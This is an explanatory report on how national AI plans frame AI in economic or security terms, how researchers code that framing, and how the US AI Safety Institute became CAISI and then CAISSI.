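# Economic and security framing in national AI plans and the safety institutions that followed

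## What do economic and security framing mean, and what could they change?

A national AI plan, sometimes called a strategy or programme, is a government document that sets goals and measures for artificial intelligence (AI) across a whole country. Governments began publishing such plans in 2016. Some describe AI mainly as a source of growth, while others discuss a contest with rival states or dangers from the technology itself. From November 2023 on, many of the same governments founded organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Some also passed laws that put safety duties on developers. Defence ministries wrote rules for military AI, a few of them much earlier.

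A government that sees AI as a source of economic growth seems unlikely to build the same institutions as one that sees it as a weapon, though this expectation may be wrong. Testing it requires defining terms carefully, because "framing", "security" and "safety" each have more than one meaning in the literature.

### Framing

To frame an issue is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (Entman, 1993). Writers can use framing to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though not every text does all four. In Entman's example, American journalists during the cold war presented civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression as atheistic and offered support for the other side as the remedy. Similarly, a government would frame AI economically if it wrote about slow adoption in small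 firms, blamed a shortage of engineers, offered training grants and left out cyberattacks.

To show how much framing can matter, Entman cites a well-known experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they said one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they said 400 people would die under that same programme, 22 percent chose it. The effect is large, but the subjects were answering a short question, while a ministry has months, advisers and many other documents to read. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers.

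The policy scholars Donald Schön and Martin Rein describe frames as "underlying structures of belief, perception, and appreciation" (quoted in Braun, *Between representation and narration*), through which people make sense of a confusing situation and decide how to act on it. An official who thinks of AI as something like electricity, for instance, will treat a shortage of computer chips as a supply problem, while one who thinks of it as something like a weapon will see the shortage as a weakness that an enemy could exploit. On this view, frames are in how officials think, and the wording of a plan is only evidence of them, possibly poor evidence, because officials can write about growth while thinking about rivals.

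Braun also describes studies in which scholars use frames to explain why institutions came into being, including the European Union's (EU) single market and its market for defence equipment. These scholars argue that framing matters most when nobody is sure what the problem is or which institution should handle it. AI in 2023 came fairly close to that condition because the models were new and, in most countries, no ministry had an undisputed claim to them.

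### Securitization

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. The idea comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* ties security to survival. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they thought people could present an issue as a matter of life and death in any of five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. An economic issue can therefore become a security issue even when no army is involved.

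The process begins with what philosophers call a speech act, an utterance that performs the action it describes. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the three authors' examples, which are betting, making a promise and naming a ship. But *‘Securitization’ revisited* quotes Buzan and his co-authors as writing that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". A minister who tells parliament that a new AI model could help terrorists make a pathogen, and asks for power to block its release, has made a securitizing move, but the issue is securitized only if parliament agrees.

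Critics have complained that the theory is vague about who the audience is. *'Securitization' revisited* gives the example of Tony Blair, who in 2003 got Parliament's formal consent to invade Iraq without persuading the British public, so it is unclear which of them was the audience. One scholar has proposed treating a change of policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a threat. That test doesn't work here, because if a new institution counts as proof of securitization, nobody can then ask whether securitization produced the institution. It is safer to separate security framing, which officials do in a text, from securitization, which also requires other people to accept that framing.

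### Economic framing and the two forms of security framing

Economic framing presents AI mainly as a way to increase productivity, growth, jobs or exports. Security framing presents AI mainly as a matter of national security. Security framing takes two forms, which can lead to quite different policies.

In strategic-competition framing, the danger is falling behind a rival state. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of US Vice President JD Vance, who warned at the 2025 AI summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes would use AI to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance. It argues that once politicians talk this way, policy choices with several legitimate answers become yes-or-no questions of national survival.

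In threat framing, the danger is harm done with or by AI, such as cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control over a system, whether or not a rival state is involved. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) places the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in the same "security-critical" group as civil nuclear power, aviation and risky life sciences research. On that basis, it argues for a legal duty to report incidents after a model's release, with a government agency in charge.

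"Threat" has a different meaning in some of the wider literature. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish threat-based language, in which a speaker names an adversary and calls for urgent action, from risk-based language, in which the speaker describes diffuse future harms and calls for precaution. Their threat-based category therefore includes much of what this report calls strategic-competition framing. A government can also discuss AI-made weapons, a classic subject of threat framing, in the calm language of risk management.

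"Competitiveness" is the most troublesome word in national plans because it can belong to either economic or strategic-competition framing. A workable rule is to ask what harm the government says would follow from failure. The framing is economic if the stated harm is lost income (fewer exports, lower wages, firms moving abroad), and strategic competition if it is a weaker position against a rival state, even when the whole passage is about factories. The rule matters because governments do move economic policy from one framing to the other. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) traces how the European Commission recast subsidies for chips and the supply of raw materials as security policy, in response to China and the United States using economic dependence as a weapon. Under the rule, those measures count as strategic competition, even though they are all familiar to economists.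 Where officials name both harms, both framings are present, and the researchers who code national plans have to decide how to weigh them.

### What governments built

An evaluation body is a state-backed organisation that tests the capabilities, risks and safeguards of AI models. The best-known examples are the AI safety institutes, which governments began to found in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the earliest three, in Britain, the United States and Japan. Britain and the United States have since renamed theirs, so the paper is now a historical account of the original model.

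The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with about £100 million in funding. The United States and Britain announced their institutes in the same month, the American one with a budget of $10 million, and Japan followed in February 2024. All three were government bodies with technical staff, and they concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, leaving the rest of AI policy to other agencies. None had regulatory powers. Their main work was safety evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous or whether its safeguards hold. The British institute tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, whether they could act autonomously in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round the safeguards. The institutes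 also did research, developed standards, and cooperated with companies and with one another. As of autumn 2024, only Britain had published much about actual tests.

The three institutes all sat in economic or scientific parts of government. Britain's was in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, America's was in the Department of Commerce, and Japan's was under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Yet biological weapons have little to do with trade. Araujo and colleagues also report the opposite complaint, that institutes so focused on safety might neglect national competitiveness.

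A safety mandate is a legal or official duty for developers or a public body to test, report on or reduce risks from AI. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain size to tell the government about their training and their test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such a duty doesn't require securitization, since drug makers and airlines have similar ones. Military AI rules are the laws, directives, principles and international commitments on how armed forces develop and use AI, such as a directive that a human commander must be able to stop an autonomous weapon.

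### From the plan to the institution

Suppose a government's plan describes AI as a source of growth. The ministry for industry or science is the obvious choice to lead the work. Officials there hire their usual experts, such as computer scientists, economists and specialists in technical standards, and ask the treasury for money by pointing to adoption and exports. When they set up a testing programme, they look for faults that their experts recognise and that they can justify spending money on, perhaps unreliable answers that would put customers off.

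If the plan had focused on national danger instead, each of these choices might have been different. The work might have gone to a defence or interior ministry, whose officials would recruit from the intelligence services and weapons laboratories, defend their budget by citing the threat of attack, and look first for models that could help attackers.

Much of this chain is inference, but its first link has some theoretical support. In a later article, *Primary and secondary reframing*, Martin Rein describes how people recast work to fit the logic of their own field when a government moves it to them from another policy domain. If Rein is right, the choice of ministry may matter more than the wording that led to it. A cabinet could publish a plan about growth, hand model testing to a security agency for convenience, and end up with a security institution.

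The closest parallel for the later links is the study of EU industrial policy, which identifies three ways in which a security frame changed how the EU governs. The Commission created new coordinating bodies. It moved from enforcing competition rules after the fact to screening risks in advance, with emergency powers in reserve. It also won over businesses that had opposed intervention, by presenting intervention as protection for the single market. According to the study, the language went further than the law because money was short and member states disagreed. That caveat applies at least as strongly to AI plans, some of which are years older than the institutions they might have shaped.

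The chain yields predictions about five features of an evaluation body: whether it exists, which department houses it, which risks it covers, what powers it has and what it publishes.

| Feature | Economic framing | Strategic-competition framing | Threat framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Testing starts late, inside an existing research or standards agency | A body survives only if it helps the country stay ahead | A dedicated body appears early |
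| Parent department | Industry, science or digital affairs | Defence or intelligence | Interior or civil protection |
| Risks covered | Unreliability, bias, breaches of privacy | Rivals' models, theft of domestic models, foreign dependence | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control |
| Powers | Voluntary tests and standards | Controls on exports and foreign models, few duties for domestic firms | Compulsory reporting and access, power to stop a release |
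| Publicity | Methods and results open for firms to use | Rivals' weaknesses published, domestic results secret | Findings published, dangerous details withheld |

The publicity row is a weak test. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list secrecy among the measures that threat-based language justifies, but an industry ministry may also keep results quiet to protect a company's trade secrets. The powers row is a better test because strategic competition and threat framing favor different powers. A government that fears losing a race has reason to spare its own developers, while one that fears the models themselves has reason to constrain them. The two framings can still support the same measure. For example, a government might order its companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, which would also help keep the models from terrorists.

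The first three institutes fit the table poorly. Their parent departments and lack of powers match the economic column, but their list of risks matches the threat column. Perhaps framing shaped some features and not others. Araujo and colleagues find that the process leading to Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 heavily influenced all three institutes, so the Americans and the Japanese may instead have borrowed the British list.

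### The opposite hypothesis

Alternatively, framing may change nothing, and officials may add the wording to decisions they have made for other reasons, such as existing law or pressure from industry. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) comes close to this view. Guo and Zhang mapped which words appear close together in official texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. All three governments wrote about safety and risk, but the word most strongly associated with safety was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones, where a single word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. They conclude that old institutional habits determine how each government responds to a shared sense of alarm, with European officials certifying products, American officials managing risks sector by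 sector, and Chinese officials guarding social order.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The European texts include the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so the prominence of certification terms is evidence of what the EU enacted, but not of why. Either framing or institutional habit could have produced the same pattern.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's results suggest that institutions may shape framing, as well as the reverse. They coded 25 American texts by theme. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In Biden's executive order, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. They infer that an agency's mandate shapes its language. But the documents also come from different presidencies, and the researchers could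 not rule out that politics accounts for part of the gap. Entman had made a related point about news, calling the frame in a text "the imprint of power", and a plan's framing may likewise reflect which ministry had prevailed before the plan was written.

The best evidence should come from governments that changed their framing. If framing matters, officials should start writing about AI differently before the lead ministry, the budget or the law changes. If it is only wording, we would expect either a renamed institution with the same staff, tests and powers, or new vocabulary that appears only after a reorganisation.

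## How do researchers measure the framing of a national AI plan?

Researchers need to measure how officials write about AI to find out whether the writing changed before or after an institution did. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) sorts earlier studies of AI policy documents by method. In thematic analysis, people read the texts and label passages by hand. In topic modelling, software finds words that tend to occur together, and researchers decide what each group of words is about. A growing number of studies combine the two. Some researchers now use large language models to label the texts, which is much faster but introduces other problems.

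Most of this work is about growth, research and ethics. Little of it measures security, so it is of limited help in distinguishing economically framed plans from security-framed ones.

### Counting what plans mention

The simplest approach is to record whether a plan mentions a subject at all. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for plans from 205 states and found that 95 had one. They coded 74 national plans available in English, counting updated versions separately. They read each plan once to draw up a list of codes and again to mark each code as present or absent, copying the supporting text into a spreadsheet.

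Almost all the governments promised to support research (71 of 74 plans) and ethical use of AI (68). Building national capacity was a goal in 61 plans and becoming an AI leader in 59. Human rights were a goal in 23 plans and national security in only 15.

On these figures, about one plan in five has a security goal, but a plan with a single sentence on defence gets the same code as one that is mostly about defence. The popular goal of becoming an AI leader is also hard to interpret, because plans get the same code whether the government hopes to sell more software or fears a rival's army. Some of those 59 plans could therefore contain strategic-competition framing that the count does not include.

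In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, a 2023 study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Denford, Dawson and Desouza divided 34 countries' plans into six elements, such as data management and AI governance, and each element into components. The element "algorithmic management", for example, consists of ethics, bias, transparency and trust. They marked which components each plan discussed, then used cluster analysis, which groups similar cases, to rate every country high, medium or low on each element. The United States rated high on all six and Canada low on all six. They concluded that China, India and Japan focused largely on AI's promise, while the United States was much more concerned with its perils.

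A high rating means that officials wrote about a subject, but they may have had little intention of acting on it. Russia rated high on algorithmic management, to the researchers' surprise, because its plan discusses bias and transparency. China rated high on AI governance, which includes regulation and risks, although the researchers placed it among the countries focused on AI's promise.

Denford and colleagues found no plan that named defence among the industries it meant to support with AI. Yet they had earlier estimated that the Department of Defense accounted for about 85 percent of US federal spending on AI in 2022. The industries named in the US plan were therefore a poor guide to where most of that money went.

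### Measuring emphasis

Other researchers try to measure how much weight a plan gives to each subject. In *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, May 2026), Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest plan from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They scored the meaning of the text instead of counting keywords, so two plans could get similar scores even if they used different words. They then grouped the countries by their scores.

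The study challenges the common idea that every country follows an American, European or Chinese model, and its groups do fit that idea badly. The United States shares a group with Britain, Bangladesh and Brazil, Germany with Saudi Arabia, and China with India, Japan and Singapore. However, none of the eight themes is security. If a government wrote that it needed more data centres to stay ahead of an enemy, the passage could only be counted under a theme such as growth or data. Sharing a group therefore doesn't mean that China and Japan are equally worried about rivals or attacks.

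Zhumadilov, in *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, uses a method closer to Entman's definition of framing. Language models identify the problems, causes, moral judgments and remedies in the plans of 86 countries, published in several languages between 2017 and 2026, and people then check the results. Each plan receives "frame salience scores", which measure the share of emphasis given to each frame. In the preliminary results, most plans combine several frames, and capacity-building is the most common emphasis. Frames about sovereignty and dependence on foreign suppliers are concentrated among lower-income and middle-power states. This design is probably the most suitable for comparing economic and security framing, provided that its categories separate the two.

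Frames are hard to separate because they often appear together. In *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, Ulnicane (2022) examined 49 documents from the EU and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018, for two frames: technology as a source of growth and competitiveness, and technology as a way to tackle problems like disease and climate change. Both frames were common, often side by side, and the documents contained almost nothing about whether the two aims might conflict. Some of the documents came from consultancies and think tanks, so the finding applies to the policy debate as a whole rather than to governments alone.

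Ulnicane's economic frame also includes the idea of a contest whose winner gains political, military and economic superiority. The military part of that idea would count as strategic competition under the previous section's test, which is based on the harm a government expects from failure. A study can therefore report a lot of economic framing partly because its economic category is broad.

Urgent language is also weak evidence of security framing unless the text gives a security reason for the urgency. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analysed 22 plans, totalling 1,068 pages, from 21 countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. They found three recurring narratives. Governments attached social values to AI, tied it to national identity (the Czechs pointed out that a Czech writer had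 coined the word "robot"), and set fear beside hope to make action seem urgent. The Belgian government, for instance, promised people more time for family and creativity, then warned that the country risked falling behind. The passage is anxious, but it mentions no enemy or attack.

### Why the studies disagree about the same country

The United States is the clearest case. In a 2023 Brookings study, Denford and colleagues described it as unusually worried about the dangers of AI, while Antoine and Chalmers put it in a growth-oriented group. Antoine and Chalmers used a different document, the 2025 Action Plan, which came from a different administration. They add that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have changed the country's classification again.

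The reasons Canada's classification differs between the two studies are less obvious. Canada rated low on everything in the Brookings study, but Antoine and Chalmers placed it in a group that stresses ethics and regulation. Canada published a plan in 2017 and an updated one in 2022, so the two teams may have used different versions. The scoring probably matters as well, because a present-or-absent count favours long plans that touch on everything over short plans that concentrate on a few subjects.

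The two studies roughly agree on China, India and Japan, placing all three among the countries that stress what AI can deliver. This result depends more on the studies' categories than on the documents, because neither study was designed to test whether any of the three countries wanted those benefits for security reasons.

Researchers can disagree about how to classify a single phrase. The German government wanted "AI made in Germany" to become an internationally recognised mark of quality. Bucher and colleagues read this as an appeal to national pride, but a coder who asked what Germany stood to lose would probably answer "exports" and classify the phrase as economic.

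### Language models as coders

Researchers can use a language model to label documents far faster than a person could. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) piloted this approach on more than 950 documents about AI governance. According to the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model too readily reported that a document covered a topic when the text merely contained governance-related language. In a study of framing, a model with the same flaw could label every mention of "risk" as threat framing. The documents are also mostly US federal ones, so they are a poor guide to other countries.

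The choice of model also affects the result. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) used five models to rate how similar AI safety documents were, which revealed differences that a researcher using only one of them would have missed. The models' ratings differed widely on some subjects, including content authentication, and on several subjects for one Canadian document.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) show in *Reproducibility is not construct validity* that a model can give consistent scores over repeated runs without measuring what it is meant to measure. They used texts from 348 organisations that had also answered survey questions about their concerns in the European Commission's public consultation on AI regulation. A model rated each text from 0 to 5 on its concern about safety, its concern about rights and the importance it gave to explainability. The scores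 were nearly identical over five runs, with an agreement measure above 0.99 out of 1. But they barely matched the organisations' own survey answers, with correlations of 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none.

The model was not necessarily wrong, because Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that it measured how prominent a concern was in a public text, while organisations reported in the survey how strongly they felt it. Business associations, for example, expressed more concern about AI in their texts than in the survey. National plans are also public texts, and researchers seldom have a survey of the officials who wrote them. Coding by hand has the same limit, since a human reader also sees only what the government chose to publish.

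### Germany's 2018 plan, coded by hand

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) is useful to practise on because it lists several aims as equal in rank. The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour wrote it together. The table gives ten short passages from its foreword, goals and opening chapters. A passage is "rights-based" here if it presents AI mainly as a matter of protecting people's freedoms, dignity or control over their lives.

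| | Passage, in summary | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help companies use AI so that they thrive in international competition | Economic |
| 2 | Make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI and safeguard competitiveness | Economic |
| 3 | Turn business models that use AI into "new top exports" | Economic |
| 4 | Respond to the international race for talent, technology, data and investment | Economic |
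| 5 | Protect AI systems from manipulation and misuse, and prevent risks to public security | Security |
| 6 | Place AI in a setting that upholds social values and individual rights | Rights-based |
| 7 | Follow ethical and legal principles that fit a liberal democratic constitution | Rights-based |
| 8 | Put workers at the centre, with self-determination and protection of health | Rights-based |
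| 9 | Guarantee room for cultural and media freedoms | Rights-based |
| 10 | Keep critical hardware and software "under our control", with no dependency on third parties | Ambiguous |

Even the clear passages require some judgment. The export passage also calls for respecting people's right to control their data, so a stricter coder might count it twice. The "race" in passage 4 could be read as strategic competition, although the passage names no rival state and says Germany might lose talent and investment.

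Passage 10 is the difficult one to classify. It describes technological sovereignty, the idea that a country should be able to make or control the technology it relies on, without using the term. The World Economic Forum's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats AI sovereignty as an element of long-term competitiveness, which would make the passage economic. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, describes Britain's pursuit of sovereign AI as having a national security rationale, which would make it security. The German text, however, presents control over components as necessary for AI to respect European values such as citizens' control over their personal data, and on that reading the passage is rights-based.

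A code's share is the number of passages with that code divided by the total number of passages. Economic and rights-based framing tie across the nine clear passages, and the coding of passage 10 can put either one ahead.

| How the coder treats passage 10 | Economic | Security | Rights-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| Economic | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Security | 40% | 20% | 40% |
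| Rights-based | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The coding of one passage about computer chips determines whether Germany's plan is mainly economic or mainly rights-based, and it can also double the security share. Splitting the passage equally among the three codes would restore the tie but hide the disagreement. The harm test favours the rights-based reading because the government names loss of control over personal data as the danger. The security reading also has some support, because the government goes on to mention critical infrastructure.

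The choice of passages matters at least as much. These ten come from the part of the plan where the government sets out its principles. Later chapters deal with transferring research to business, founding companies and vocational training, so coding the whole text would probably raise the economic share.

### What a plan leaves out

Even perfect coding would measure only a plan's text. Bucher and colleagues also interviewed three policy experts who had worked on national plans, and one of the researchers had sat on three drafting committees. The drafters wrote for companies, civil society and the general public as well as other officials. One adviser described wanting to calm "hysteria" in the media, and another recalled that one country's president had imposed the rhetoric. Three interviews are limited evidence, but they suggest that a government can be worried and still publish a reassuring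 plan.

Governments often set out their military aims in documents other than their national AI plans. Faveri and Bhasin suggest this is one reason why only 15 of 74 plans have national security as a goal. They give the example of Canada's 2026 *Defence Industrial Strategy*, which discusses AI throughout. Their definition of a national plan also excluded strategies for a single sector, such as the Canadian defence department's strategy for its own use of AI, so the figure of 15 partly depends on what they counted as a plan. None of these datasets include secret documents, where governments are presumably most open about rivals and weapons.

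Language differences are another source of error. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 plans because they were not in English, and acknowledge that they may have missed goals that only those governments had. Bucher and colleagues used online tools to translate the plans of Cyprus, France, Italy and Latvia, and two of them checked the results. They found one error, an abbreviation for AI left in its Greek form. But even an accurate translation can mislead when two languages don't draw the same distinctions, as with safety and security in English and Chinese.

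Governments also revise their plans. Germany updated its 2018 strategy in 2020, partly in response to new developments in AI. Faveri and Bhasin report that by 2025 most major economies had revised their plans or were doing so, and that the newer versions paid more attention to computing power, control over data and safety. A single label for "Germany" or "the United States" mixes plans from different periods. Researchers can avoid this by coding each version separately, which also lets them compare one country's plans before and after a revision.

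### A rule for comparing countries

Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, argue that different national narratives lead the United States, China and the EU to adopt policies that clash. A fair test of such a claim has to keep the narrative and the policy apart, so a coder must not infer a country's framing from its institutions. The rule for the countries compared here is as follows:

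1. Use the national plan that was in force before the government founded the body or passed the law in question. If there are several versions, code each one separately.
2. Read the title, the foreword and the stated goals, and use the harm test to code each aim as economic, strategic competition or threat framing. Aims about rights or public services go under "other".
3. Count an aim under two framings if the government names both harms. If it names none and the context doesn't supply one, leave the aim out.
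4. Call a framing dominant only if it stays ahead on every reasonable reading of the ambiguous passages. Otherwise, call the plan mixed.
5. Report defence strategies, speeches and budgets alongside the plan, without adding them to its score.

The result is given in words because a percentage would suggest more precision than the German example can support. Under this rule, Germany's 2018 plan is mixed, with economic and rights-based aims about equally prominent and a small amount of threat framing.

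## What did the United States build as its plans turned to strategic competition?

The United States is a good case for testing whether framing matters. Its government has described AI in several ways since 2016, and one small office in the Commerce Department has tested AI models since 2023, under three names. If framing shaped that office, its work should have changed after the government's language changed.

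### The plans from 2016 to 2023

In October 2016, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a research plan, followed in December by a report on automation and jobs. These documents were mostly about research, public services, employment and fairness. Their discussions of safety usually concerned making systems such as self-driving cars reliable. They contained little about rival states, so by the harm test their framing is partly economic and partly about public benefit.

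President Trump moved towards strategic competition in February 2019, when he launched the American AI Initiative by executive order. He linked leadership in AI to national security as well as prosperity, and told agencies to keep important AI technology from rival states, although most of the measures concerned research, data and training. He also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to plan the government's part in writing technical standards for AI, four years before anyone asked the agency to test models for dangerous abilities.

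The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence went much further in its final report of March 2021. Its members warned that the country was not ready to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and named China as the main rival. The report was advisory, not a national plan, but it was widely read in Washington. The government still took more than two years to found an evaluation body, so fear of a rival was evidently not enough to produce one. There was also less to test at the time, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

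President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is harder to classify because no single framing dominates. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists innovation, competition, privacy, discrimination and lost jobs among its subjects. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes the aim as "seizing the promise and managing the risks" of AI.

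Yet Biden based the order's reporting duty on a security law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including how they protected them from theft. The government could demand information but could not stop a company from releasing a model.

### The AI Safety Institute

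The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute within days of the order and placed it in NIST. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute's mission is to "advance the science of AI safety" and address the risks of advanced systems, and that its tests and guidelines should speed up safe innovation. The institute therefore had an economic justification as well as a safety one, even at its founding.

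The institute made the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Both companies promised it access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The two institutes later published joint tests of American models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of such bodies. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, the network has ten members, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and the EU.

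In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which covers safe development, international governance and the use of AI for national security, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Biden divided the testing of AI models between a civilian office and an intelligence agency. He named the institute as the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, and he told the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to defend government networks, to develop classified tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks.

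Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The institute survived, though in February Fortune (2025) reported fears of severe staff cuts. Some of its defenders made their case on competitive grounds. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive", and Fortune ran further objections under the heading "A gift to China".

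### Two new names

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The announcement on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page promised gains for both economic and national security. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, but CIO Dive reported that Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

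The AI safety institute's tasks changed more than its powers. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden AI safety institute to create new innovation centre* describes the new centre making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for national security risks, as the institute had already done. Lutnick added the study of foreign AI systems and the state of international competition.

The national plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (House Science Committee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026), came out in July 2025, a month after the new name. On the same day, Trump signed three orders, on politically neutral language models in government, faster building of data centres and exports of American AI (Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*). The law firm Skadden identifies "constant vigilance against foreign adversaries"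 and the use of export controls as themes of the plan (*White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025).

Strategic competition gives the plan its title and is stronger here than in any earlier American plan, but the promised rewards are economic as well as military. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website from autumn 2026, also promises "economic and security rewards" for whoever builds the largest AI industry. Under the harm test, such passages count as both strategic competition and economic framing, so a strict coder would call the plan mixed, with those two framings close together and threat framing behind them.

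CAISI kept testing models even though people had expected a turn from safety to acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* explains that CAISI staff would work in classified settings and study models with their safeguards reduced or removed, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. The Commerce Department took the page about these agreements off its website later that month without saying why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

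Transformer's July 2026 article also reports that CAISI had about $15 million for the year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Britain's institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. CAISI's experts were highly regarded and included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. But no company or agency was legally required to listen to them.

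Its leadership was unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) links his removal to a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months.

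On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. That autumn, CAISI was renamed a second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mission text, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps the tasks Lutnick set in 2025 but replaces "AI" with "SI". These tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

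| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Department | Commerce (NIST) | Commerce (NIST) | Commerce (NIST) |
| Mission | Advance the science of AI safety; address risks from advanced AI | Improve the security of AI; test for national security risks; assess foreign systems and competition | Same as CAISI |
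| Main risks | Misuse and safety failures of advanced models | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden flaws in rivals' models | Same as CAISI |
| Powers | None; voluntary agreements | None; voluntary agreements | None; voluntary agreements |
| Money | $10 million at its founding | About $15 million in 2026 | Shares CAISI's 2026 budget |
| Publications | Tests of American models with Britain; guidelines | Tests of Chinese models; guidelines | Guidelines on incidents and on measuring how much AI helps a user do harm |

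### Mythos and executive order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software. Such a model can help hospitals and banks repair their systems, but it can also help criminals break into them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites the release as one reason for executive order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2.

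Trump had nearly signed a stricter version in May. CyberScoop reported that the draft would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement. According to the Brennan Center, he worried that it would stifle innovation. The venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser until March, dropped his opposition once officials cut the testing period to 30 days.

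The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by praising the removal of "bureaucratic constraints" on developers, then acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national security problems. The opening section includes all three framings: investment and innovation, theft of American ideas by adversaries, and threats to computer systems.

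Under its central mechanism, a developer may ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", for example when it has almost finished one that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Officials use a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of the model's cyber abilities, and compare the result with a threshold that they have also set. The director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting several others, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

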